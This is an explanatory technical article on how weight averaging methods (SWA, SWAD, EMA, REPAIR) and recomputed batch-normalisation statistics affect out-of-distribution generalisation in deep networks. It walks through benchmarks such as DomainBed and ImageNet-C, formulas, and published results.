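# Weight averaging and batch-normalisation statistics as means to out-of-distribution generalisation in deep networks

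## What distribution shift, weight averaging and batch normalisation are

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. One example comes from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Ecologists use image classifiers to sort the pictures by species. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained such a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misidentified the animal in 19.06% of new pictures from the same locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine other locations in the region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first. Both sets of locations had the same species in similar overall frequencies, so the mix of animals probably does not explain the higher error.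 The locations differed in background, lighting and camera.

A neural network is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets step by step. In-distribution accuracy is the network's accuracy on test data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on data from a different distribution. Two methods aim to narrow the gap between them with little extra computation and no new architecture or labels. The first averages the weights of several versions of the same network. The second changes how the network obtains the means and variances stored in its batch-normalisation layers.

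### Types of shift

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its label, $p_s$ the source (training) distribution and $p_t$ the target distribution. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p_s(x) \neq p_t(x)$, that leaves the distribution of labels for a given input unchanged, $p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x)$. The camera traps nearly fit this definition, since a coyote is still a coyote in front of an unfamiliar hillside. The fit is not exact because each location has its own mix of species, so the background carries some information about the label.

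Under correlation shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. The standard example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours. Colour and label correlate strongly in the training data, and the correlation flips at test time. A network that learned to predict the label from the colour can then do worse than random guessing.

Support mismatch occurs when the target domain contains inputs that have zero probability under the source. For example, a network trained only on photographs may have to classify cartoons, but its training data do not determine how cartoons should be labelled. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) treat the resulting error as a separate term and suggest that pretraining can reduce it by mapping both domains into a shared feature space.

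Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned the distinction into two measurable quantities. Let $z$ range over features that do not determine the label, such as colour or drawing style, and let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions. Let $\mathcal{S}$ hold the feature values that only one of the two distributions contains, and $\mathcal{T}$ those that both contain. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)|\,dz .$$

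Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1, and the square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. To estimate them, Ye and colleagues trained a network to predict which environment an example came from and compared the densities of the features it used. Diversity shift dominated in most domain generalisation datasets, while correlation shift dominated in Colored MNIST. ImageNet-V2, a remake of a well-known test set that looks just like the original, showed non-trivial correlation shift.

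Papers use the term "diversity shift" differently. Ye and colleagues count only features that are present in either the training or the test data but not both, which makes diversity shift close to support mismatch. Ramé and colleagues use "diversity shift" and "covariate shift" as synonyms, while *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls diversity shift a generalisation of covariate shift. The choice of definition matters little for most image benchmarks, since new styles and backgrounds change the inputs in all of these senses. It matters more for theory, because a theorem that assumes overlapping inputs does not cover the cartoons.

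### What a method may know about the target

In domain generalisation, the learner receives labelled data from several source domains and no data from the target domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) contrasts this with unsupervised domain adaptation, where unlabelled target inputs are available during training. Test-time adaptation also uses unlabelled target inputs, but it uses them to adapt a model that is already trained.

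Schneider and colleagues argue that adaptation is often realistic, because a medical scanner distorts every image in the same way and a car in a sandstorm records many frames in the same weather. They propose scoring models in three scenarios: one image at a time (the "ad hoc" rule of most benchmarks), batches of 8 images that share a corruption, and all 50,000 images with that corruption. Comparing an ad hoc score with an adapted score doesn't show which method is better, because the adapted model has received extra information. Plain weight averaging needs no target data, so it fits the stricter ad hoc scenario.

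### Benchmarks and protocols

DomainBed, a test suite from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, is the usual benchmark for domain generalisation. Papers on weight averaging, such as *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021), mostly report results on five of its datasets. The last column below gives the OOD accuracy that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled source data.

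| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | ERM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | four photo collections | 10,729 | 5 | 77.4 |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product, real | 15,588 | 65 | 67.5 |
| TerraIncognita | four camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 | 47.2 |
| DomainNet | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 586,575 | 345 | 41.2 |

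The protocol trains a network on all domains but one and tests it on the held-out domain. It repeats this for every domain and averages the results, which means four rounds of training for PACS. The network is a ResNet-50, a common convolutional architecture, pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet.

Choosing the learning rate and other settings also requires validation data. The selection method that matters most for weight averaging sets aside 20% of each source domain, pools these parts and keeps the model that scores best on the pool. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried selecting on data from the test domain, which they call an oracle and do not accept as a valid benchmark. Oracle selection raises the ERM average on the five datasets above from 63.8% to 65.3%. This 1.5-point gain is about as large as the 1.6-point lead Cha and colleagues had over the best earlier method, so comparing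 results obtained with different selection rules can make a method look better when it isn't. Under the same selection rule, none of the eight specialised algorithms in the original study beat ERM by more than a point on average.

A different family of tests starts from ImageNet itself, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, use five natural shifts, so called because nobody altered the pictures after collecting them:

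- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh reproduction of the ImageNet test set.
- ImageNet-R holds renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 classes.
- ImageNet Sketch holds sketches.
- ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A holds natural photos, from 200 classes, that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

A ResNet-50 therefore scores low on ImageNet-A partly because of how the set was built. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to score higher on the shifted sets, so Wortsman and colleagues also report "effective robustness", the model's accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score.

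ImageNet-C tests synthetic shifts. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, among them noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the mean corruption error is

$$\text{mCE}(f) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} ,$$

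usually multiplied by 100. Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the mean. An mCE is therefore a ratio and not an error rate. A standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, about three quarters of AlexNet's errors, and the smaller SqueezeNet exceeds 100. The rules discourage training on the test corruptions.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, including tissue slides from different hospitals, satellite images and product reviews. Some test generalisation to unseen domains, and others test performance on every subpopulation of the training data. The camera-trap set, iWildCam, has 203,029 photos from 323 cameras. ERM's macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally, was 47.0 on cameras it had trained on and 31.0 on new ones. WILDS selects models on a separate OOD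 validation set, which for iWildCam contains photos from a third group of cameras. This gives more information about shift than DomainBed's source validation does. Koh and colleagues warn that such a gap can overstate the effect of shift if the new domains are harder, but they consider this unlikely for iWildCam because they assigned its many cameras to the splits at random. Camera traps are still used to test models under shift. *WildIng* (2026), for example, evaluates a wildlife model on Terra Incognita and on pictures from the African savanna.

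### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that standardises the signals inside a network. In an image network each layer produces a number of channels, each a map of how strongly some feature appears at each position. For a value $x$ in one channel, a batch-normalisation (BN) layer computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\,\hat{x} + \beta .$$

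The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are the BN statistics, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to lower the loss, also sets the scale and shift parameters, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The statistics are instead calculated directly from data.

In training mode, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ over all images and positions in the current mini-batch, the small group of examples used in one training step. Its output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch. In evaluation mode, the layer uses stored statistics that represent the whole training set, so an image gets the same output regardless of the rest of the batch, and the layer reduces to a fixed linear map.

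Most software fills the store with a running average. After each training step with batch mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$, it sets

$$\mu_{\text{run}} \leftarrow \lambda\,\mu_{\text{run}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_B, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{run}} \leftarrow \lambda\,\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_B^2 .$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the last ten batches carry about 65% of the weight. The network's weights change at every step, so each of those batches passed through a slightly different network, and the stored values lag behind the current one. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, measured the effect of this lag by holding the weights fixed and recomputing the statistics. In a large-batch run on ImageNet, 30 epochs (passes over the data) into training, validation error was 52.8% with the running average and 39.4% with recomputed statistics. At the end of the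 run, the errors were 24.0% and 23.7%. Between 1,000 and 10,000 images were enough for the recomputation.

Distribution shift also makes the stored values a poor match for the data. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and darker pictures at a new site give it a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After standardisation the channel has mean −1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, whereas in training it had a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. This shift between training and test data differs from what Ioffe and Szegedy called "internal covariate shift", which is the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs during training as earlier layers change.

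### Weight averages and ensembles

Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ be the weights of $M$ networks with the same architecture, and let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output for input $x$. A weight average is one network with the element-wise mean of the weights, while an ensemble averages the outputs:

$$f_{\text{WA}}(x) = f\Big(x;\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m\Big), \qquad f_{\text{ENS}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(x;\theta_m).$$

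The ensemble must run all $M$ networks for every prediction, while weight averaging produces a single network to run. The weights of two networks can also be averaged unequally, as $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

If the networks differ only in a final linear layer, the two formulas give the same output, as Wortsman and colleagues note, but otherwise the outputs generally differ. For example, a toy network might multiply a positive input by $b$ and then by $a$. The settings $a=2, b=1$ and $a=1, b=2$ both double the input, and so does their ensemble, but the averaged weights, $a=b=1.5$, multiply it by 2.25. In a deep network, such discrepancies can compound until the averaged network is useless, so weight averaging depends on the networks' weights being close enough together.

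### Three operations on the statistics

The phrase "updating the BN statistics" can refer to three different procedures, which differ in what changes and in the data they need.

| Operation | Weights | Data for the statistics | Target data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing after weight averaging | new, from the average | training data | no |
| Updating during fine-tuning | changing at every step | fine-tuning batches | no |
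| Re-estimating on the target | unchanged | unlabelled target inputs | yes |

Recomputing BN statistics after weight averaging corrects a mismatch inside the model, because the averaged weights produce activations that no existing statistics describe. During fine-tuning, a BN layer in training mode updates its statistics by default, while a frozen BN layer keeps those of the pretrained model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz froze all BN layers in DomainBed's ResNet-50, reasoning that mini-batches from different domains follow different distributions. Re-estimating the statistics on target-domain data is a form of test-time adaptation, so a method that does this no longer counts as domain generalisation.

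The procedures in the first and last rows of the table are easy to confuse because the same few lines of code can perform both. The code passes images through a network with fixed weights and collects the means and variances. The procedures differ only in which images are used, and this determines whether the result still counts as a prediction about an unseen domain.

### Regularisers

A regulariser is anything in training that restricts or perturbs the fitted model so that it depends less on chance features of the training data. One example is weight decay, which penalises large weights. Ioffe and Szegedy described batch normalisation as a regulariser too, and reported that it sometimes made dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, unnecessary. Wu and Johnson attribute the effect partly to noise, since in training mode each image's signals vary with the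 other images randomly chosen for its batch. In their ImageNet experiments, validation error was lowest when the layer computed its statistics over 32 to 128 images, with smaller groups adding too much noise and larger ones too little.

This noise exists only while the layer uses batch statistics, so frozen BN removes it. Re-estimating the statistics on target data happens after training and does not restrict the fit, so by this definition it is adaptation rather than regularisation, even if it improves accuracy.

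## When two networks can be averaged, and why the result needs new normalisation statistics

Two networks trained from different random starting weights may each classify more than 90% of images correctly, yet a network with the average of their weights usually does no better than guessing. This is partly because networks are nonlinear, as in the toy network above, and partly because hidden units, the intermediate values that a layer computes, have no fixed order.

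Suppose a network has one input $x$ and two hidden units, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The first unit's input and output weights are both 1, and the second unit's are both −1, so the network's output always equals $x$. Swapping the two units gives a second network that computes the same function. But averaging the two networks' weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

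The same freedom exists in every layer of a deep network. If $W_\ell$ is the weight matrix of layer $\ell$ and $P$ is any reordering of its units, replacing $W_\ell$ with $PW_\ell$ and $W_{\ell+1}$ with $W_{\ell+1}P^{-1}$ leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 64 units has about $10^{89}$ orderings, so two separate training runs will almost certainly arrive at different ones. Removing the symmetry is one way to test this explanation. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes earlier work that fixed some of each unit's weights in advance, so that the units were no longer interchangeable. The loss stayed low along a straight line between separately trained networks of this kind, without any reordering.

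### How much training the networks must share

The usual test of whether two networks can be averaged is to follow the straight line between their weights. If $\mathcal{E}(\theta)$ is the error rate of the network with weights $\theta$, the error barrier is

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\mathcal{E}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1+\alpha\theta_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{E}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{E}(\theta_2)\big).$$

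Two networks have linear mode connectivity if this barrier is close to zero. The same definition works with the loss in place of the error rate.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much training two networks must share before the barrier disappears. They trained a network for $k$ steps, then trained two copies of it to the end, each with its own random order of examples and random alterations of the images. They measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points between the final weights, and counted the copies as connected if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

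With $k=0$ the copies started from identical random weights, so their units began in the same order. But the error at weights between them still rose to that of random guessing for every network except LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. The larger networks became connected only when the copies shared the first part of their training. CIFAR-10, in the table below, is a set of small photos in ten classes.

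| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed | Test error at the split (%) | Final test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 25 | 8.3 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 20 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | 55 | 24 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | 33 | 22 |

A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart. To rule out this explanation, Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, giving each copy a full-length training run after the split. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the first experiment.

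The connected ResNet-20 copies were still separated by more than half the distance the network covers in a whole training run, and the ResNet-50 copies by about a quarter of it. In the smaller networks, the distance between copies shrank gradually as $k$ grew, with no sudden change when the barrier vanished. The copies also continued to disagree on a similar number of test images. Whether two networks can be averaged therefore depends on the loss along the path between them, and the distance between their weights is a poor guide.

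Networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint share all of their pretraining. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared pairs of ResNet-50s that started from the same ImageNet weights with pairs that started from random weights. Both kinds of pair were trained on chest X-rays and on three DomainNet domains (real images, clipart and quickdraw), with 50,000 images for each task. The fine-tuned pairs generally had no barrier between them, and some points on the line between two networks were slightly more accurate than either network. The pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers, which were only slightly smaller when both networks started from the same random weights. These ResNet-50s had no batch normalisation, so mismatched BN statistics cannot be the only cause of such barriers.

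On clipart, the fine-tuned networks were 178 apart in weight space and the randomly initialised ones 822. On the X-rays, the distances were much closer, at 200 and 255, but only the randomly initialised pair had a barrier. The X-ray pairs differed far more in feature similarity, which in an early block was 0.82 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.009 for the randomly initialised pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure does not depend on the order of the units, so the randomly initialised networks had learned different features as well as arranging them differently.

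Neyshabur and colleagues also interpolated between networks fine-tuned on different domains, such as quickdraw and clipart, and tested the results on real images. Accuracy rose midway between the two networks. This is an early sign that averaging can help on a domain that neither network was fine-tuned on, although the pretraining data contained photographs.

A shared pretrained model does not guarantee connectivity. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from the same weights could end up in a few separate low-loss regions. Models in the same region tended to generalise in similar ways under domain shift. Reordering the units did not merge the regions, at least with the matching method tested.

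### Why the old statistics no longer fit

Even when the line between two networks is free of barriers, the stored BN statistics can be wrong for their average. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the values of the same first-layer unit in the two networks, before normalisation, over the training images. The unit is a weighted sum of the input, so in the averaged network its value is exactly $(X_1+X_2)/2$. If both values have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.2, then

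$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\Big)=\frac{1+1+2(0.2)}{4}=0.6 .$$

The BN layer has a stored variance of 1, so its output has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6}\approx 0.77$, but the next layer was trained on inputs with a standard deviation of 1. If ten layers each shrink the signal by this factor, about 8% of its original size remains. With a correlation of 0.98, the variance is 0.99, and about 95% of the signal's size remains after ten layers.

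The calculation is exact only for the first layer, because averaging has already changed the inputs to later layers, but it shows why the relation between the networks matters so much. Adding more networks makes the mismatch worse. If $M$ networks have pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance is $(1+(M-1)\rho)/M$. For ten networks, this is 0.28 when $\rho = 0.2$ and 0.98 when $\rho = 0.98$.

The shrinkage does more harm because the learned shift parameter that each BN layer adds does not shrink with the rest of the signal. As the part that depends on the image shrinks, these constants make up a growing share of the signal. *Vanishing Feature* (2024) formalises this for networks without nonlinearities by splitting each activation into a constant offset and a part that depends on the input, which accounts for all the lost variance.

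### The extra pass over the training data

The remedy is to measure the statistics again. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) brought this into wide use with stochastic weight averaging, which averages weights from a single training run. After averaging, the method makes one more pass over the training data, without labels, with the new network in training mode, and stores the means and variances of its activations. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) had already used such a pass for networks on curved paths between two trained networks, which had no running averages of their own.

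The pass must run in training mode so that each layer receives a signal of the right size while its statistics are measured. One pass can then correct every layer. In evaluation mode, the second layer's statistics would come from a signal that the first layer had already scaled wrongly.

PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.swa_utils* implements this pass in a function called `update_bn`. The function clears the stored statistics, switches the network to training mode and takes a plain average over all the batches. Early batches count as much as late ones, which makes sense because the weights are now fixed.

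The library can also average the stored statistics, which it keeps in "buffers" separate from the weights. This takes almost no computation, but it doesn't account for the correlation between the networks. In the example above, both networks have a stored variance of 1, so the average is also 1, whatever the correlation.

| Method in PyTorch | What the BN layers hold | Variance at correlation 0.2 | Variance at correlation 0.98 |
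|---|---|---|---|
| default, with no further step | statistics of the latest network | 1 | 1 |
| `use_buffers=True` | average of the stored statistics | 1 | 1 |
| `update_bn` | statistics of the averaged network | 0.6 | 0.99 |

Averaging the buffers is thus a reasonable shortcut for closely related networks, such as neighbouring snapshots from one run, but a bad one for networks with different features. The documentation reports that updating the statistics increases accuracy, but recommends testing which method works better for each problem. With frozen BN there is no choice to make, because all the fine-tuned networks share one set of statistics.

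### Variance collapse in separately trained networks

The effect is largest when the networks come from independent runs. Researchers have tried to make such networks averageable by aligning them, which means reordering the units of one to match those of the other. A common method finds the ordering that maximises the total correlation between paired units. Some researchers conjecture that sufficiently wide networks trained on the same task have no barrier between them after a suitable reordering.

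*REPAIR* (Jordan et al., 2022) found that aligning the units of two standard deep networks was not enough to make averaging them work. Even after alignment, paired units typically had a correlation of only about 0.4, so averaging cuts the first-layer variance by 30%. The variance loss grew with depth, which the paper calls variance collapse. In the last layers of an averaged VGG network on CIFAR-10 and an averaged ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the variance had fallen more than tenfold. In a 35-layer network trained on handwritten digits, it was almost zero, so the final layers gave nearly the same output for every image.

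Their correction, also called REPAIR, rescales and shifts each chosen channel so that its mean and standard deviation equal the weighted averages of those in the two original networks:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_\alpha]=(1-\alpha)\mathbb{E}[X_1]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[X_2],\qquad \mathrm{std}(X_\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{std}(X_1)+\alpha\,\mathrm{std}(X_2).$$

REPAIR inserts temporary batch-normalisation (BN) layers, passes about 5,000 training examples through the network, and then folds the new layers into the existing weights. It therefore also works for networks that never had BN. If a network already has a BN layer after every convolution, applying REPAIR to the convolution outputs alone is mathematically the same as recomputing the BN statistics.

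For two aligned ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the accuracy of the midpoint from 66.0% to 94.1%, close to the 95.5% of the original networks. For aligned ResNet-50s on ImageNet, accuracy was below 1% before correction, 53.2% after recomputing the BN statistics, and 56.5% when REPAIR also corrected the outputs of the residual blocks, the groups of layers from which a ResNet is built. Most of the improvement came from recomputing the BN statistics, which stochastic weight averaging also does. The corrected ResNet-50 was still about 20 points less accurate than the original networks. New statistics can restore the size of a signal but cannot remove differences between the two networks' features.

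Jordan and colleagues also compared batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which computes its mean and variance from each input, even at test time. For wide ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, the uncorrected midpoint scored 90.3% with layer normalisation and 32.3% with batch normalisation. After REPAIR, the scores were 93.2% and 94.4%. They suggest that layer normalisation stops the losses from compounding, whereas batch normalisation's stored statistics let them build up.

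Correcting the statistics is generally not enough without alignment. REPAIR alone helped near the two ends of the line between the networks, but the midpoint performed well only with both. Greater width can partly make up for missing alignment. In *Harmony in Diversity* (2024), averages of unaligned VGG networks did no better than chance without REPAIR, but with it, averages of networks eight times the usual width exceeded 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

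*REPAIR* also tested averaging under a shift in class frequencies. Two networks were each trained on a different half of CIFAR-100, with each half dominated by a different set of 50 classes. Several of their corrected averages beat both networks on the full test set. However, a simpler correction for the known imbalance, rescaling a single network's outputs to balance its predictions across the classes, helped more than averaging did.

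### Recent results

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) showed that extreme width can remove the need for alignment on simple datasets. They averaged independently trained ResNet-20s at 32 times the normal width and lost only 2.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The signal still shrank with depth, and the averaged network's output at layer $\ell$ was approximately $(1/2)^\ell$ times the sum of the two original outputs. This happens when each network's weights respond to its own features and hardly at all to the other network's. Accuracy stayed high because shrinking all the final scores equally does not change which class has the highest score, but the loss was high until Ito and colleagues multiplied the scores by a suitable constant. The result suggests that failure at ordinary widths may not be inherent to weight averaging, though few practitioners would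 train a network 32 times wider just to average it.

Other work has extended alignment to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) used a wider class of symmetries than reordering, including rotations of the internal features. It found paths with little or no barrier between independently trained image models and between GPT-2 language models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports such connectivity between billion-parameter pretrained transformers.

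Mismatched statistics can also cause problems in models without BN layers. Some merging methods choose each layer's weights using activation statistics from the original models, but the merged earlier layers then produce different activations. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) calls this "merging covariate shift" and found it more pronounced in a larger image transformer. This shift, too, arises inside the model and can occur even when the input images are unchanged.

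A small step from one network towards another can help even when averaging the two equally does not. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) mixed 10% of an aligned network's weights into another network and gained 0.18 points of accuracy on average, using ResNet-20s at 16 times the normal width on CIFAR-10. The same step towards an unaligned network lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and a step towards random weights at the same distance had almost no effect. The gain is tiny, but the comparison is relevant to whether averaging works as a regulariser, because the random step should also have helped if any small perturbation of the weights were enough.

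## Averaging weights along one training run

The easiest networks to average are successive versions of a single network, because they share almost all of their training. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss on each mini-batch and moves the weights a short way downhill. The learning rate sets the length of the step. Each mini-batch gives a slightly different slope, so at a constant learning rate the weights keep jittering around a low point of the loss. This jitter is usually removed by learning-rate decay, which shortens the steps towards the end of training. Averaging the weights is another way to remove it.

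### Polyak–Ruppert and exponential averages

The idea is older than deep learning. Ruppert in 1988, and Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, studied the plain mean of all the positions that SGD visits:

$$\bar\theta_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t .$$

Suppose a single weight $\theta$ has the loss $\theta^2/2$, and each estimate of the slope has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight eventually fluctuates around the minimum with a standard deviation of 0.23, while the mean of 1,000 successive values has a standard deviation of 0.03. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 would reduce the weight's standard deviation to 0.07, but the weight would approach the minimum ten times more slowly.

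Polyak and Juditsky proved that averaging converges as fast as any stochastic gradient method can, but the proof requires a convex loss, which has a single bowl-shaped valley. Deep networks have no such guarantee. A mean over the whole run also keeps the poor weights from the start of training. One solution, called tail averaging, is to start the average later. Another is the exponential moving average (EMA), in which old weights gradually fade:

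$$\bar\theta_t = \lambda\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t .$$

BN layers use the same formula for their running statistics. With $\lambda = 0.998$, the last 500 updates carry about 63% of the weight.

Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and kept five EMAs of its weights, each with a different $\lambda$. The best EMA was more accurate than the current weights throughout training. Its accuracy peaked at epoch 150, while the learning rate was still fairly high, and then fell as the learning rate decayed further. By the end the weights were barely changing, so the average and the current weights were nearly the same. The EMAs with the longest memory failed until Morales-Brotons and colleagues recomputed their BN statistics, after which long averages tended to do best. In their other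 image experiments, EMA also made networks less sensitive to wrong labels in the training data and improved transfer to new tasks.

### Stochastic weight averaging

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) gives every captured set of weights the same importance and keeps the learning rate high so that the captured weights differ. Izmailov and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train the network normally for about 75% of the usual number of epochs, or start from a fully trained network.
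2. Continue training with a fairly high constant learning rate, or with a cyclical one that falls steadily for a few epochs and then jumps back up.
3. Capture the weights after each epoch if the rate is constant, or at the end of each cycle, when the rate is lowest.
4. After each capture, update the running mean of the $n$ sets of weights averaged so far: $\theta_{\text{SWA}} \leftarrow (n\,\theta_{\text{SWA}} + \theta)/(n+1)$.
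5. Recompute the BN statistics for the final mean.

The running mean never influences the training steps. It needs storage for only one extra copy of the weights.

Izmailov and colleagues arrived at this method by plotting loss and error on planes through three sets of weights from the same run. The plots showed a broad region of good networks, with SGD's weights near its edge and their average close to its centre. The high dimension of weight space may explain this. Under strong simplifying assumptions, SGD at a constant learning rate samples from a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum. In a network with 25 million weights, each with a standard deviation of 1, almost every sample lies about 5,000 units from the minimum, but the mean of ten independent samples is only about 1,600 units away.

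The averaged weights usually have a slightly higher training loss than the final weights from normal training, but a lower test error. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to a small shift between the training-loss and test-error surfaces, which matters less at the centre of a broad region of low loss than at its edge.

On CIFAR-100, SWA raised the accuracy of a wide ResNet from 80.8% to 81.5% with the same number of epochs, and to 82.2% with 50% more. On ImageNet, ten additional epochs of SWA raised the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 77.0%, although the baseline did not receive those extra epochs. Izmailov and colleagues also trained the wide ResNet from random weights for 300 epochs at a fixed learning rate and averaged the weights from epoch 140 onwards. The individual networks had an accuracy of about 65%, but the network with the averaged weights reached 81.7%, so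 much of the individual networks' error came from their weights jittering around a good solution. Izmailov and colleagues still recommend starting from a conventionally trained network, because SWA then converges faster and more reliably.

### SWAD

These results are all in-distribution. Cha and colleagues adapted SWA to domain generalisation, where they saw two problems. The first is that SWA typically averages fewer than ten sets of weights, and the standard DomainNet run lasts less than two epochs, which leaves few sets to average. The second is overfitting on small datasets. ERM on PACS reaches its best validation accuracy within six epochs, or about 500 of the 5,000 training steps, so an average taken near the end may consist of overfitted networks.

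Their method, stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD), captures the weights after every step and uses the validation loss on the source domains to decide when to start and stop. Let $\mathcal{E}_t$ be the validation loss at measurement $t$. Averaging starts at the first $t_s$ for which

$$\mathcal{E}_{t_s} = \min(\mathcal{E}_{t_s}, \dots, \mathcal{E}_{t_s+N_s-1}),$$

and ends at the first later $t_e$ for which

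$$\min(\mathcal{E}_{t_e}, \dots, \mathcal{E}_{t_e+N_e-1}) > r\,\mathcal{E}_{t_s}.$$

Cha and colleagues set $N_s$ to 3, $N_e$ to 6, and the tolerance $r$ to 1.2 for VLCS and 1.3 for the other datasets. Suppose $r$ is 1.3 and the measured losses are 0.50, 0.35, 0.30, 0.32, 0.31, 0.33, 0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.40, 0.43 and 0.45. Averaging starts at the loss of 0.30, because neither of the next two values is lower. It ends at the first 0.40, which begins a run of six values above the threshold of 1.3 × 0.30 = 0.39.

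The table shows target-domain accuracy on DomainBed in per cent, using a ResNet-50.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, published figures | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| ERM, rerun by Cha and colleagues | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| SWA, constant learning rate | 86.9 | 76.6 | 69.3 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 65.6 |
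| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |

Cha and colleagues report that SWAD gains 3.6 points over the published ERM figures. The gain is 2.7 points over their own rerun of ERM, which is the fairer comparison. Most of the difference between these two gains comes from DomainNet, where they extended training from 5,000 to 15,000 steps because the shorter run had not converged. Longer training alone raised ERM by 3.1 points there, more than the 2.5 points that SWAD then added.

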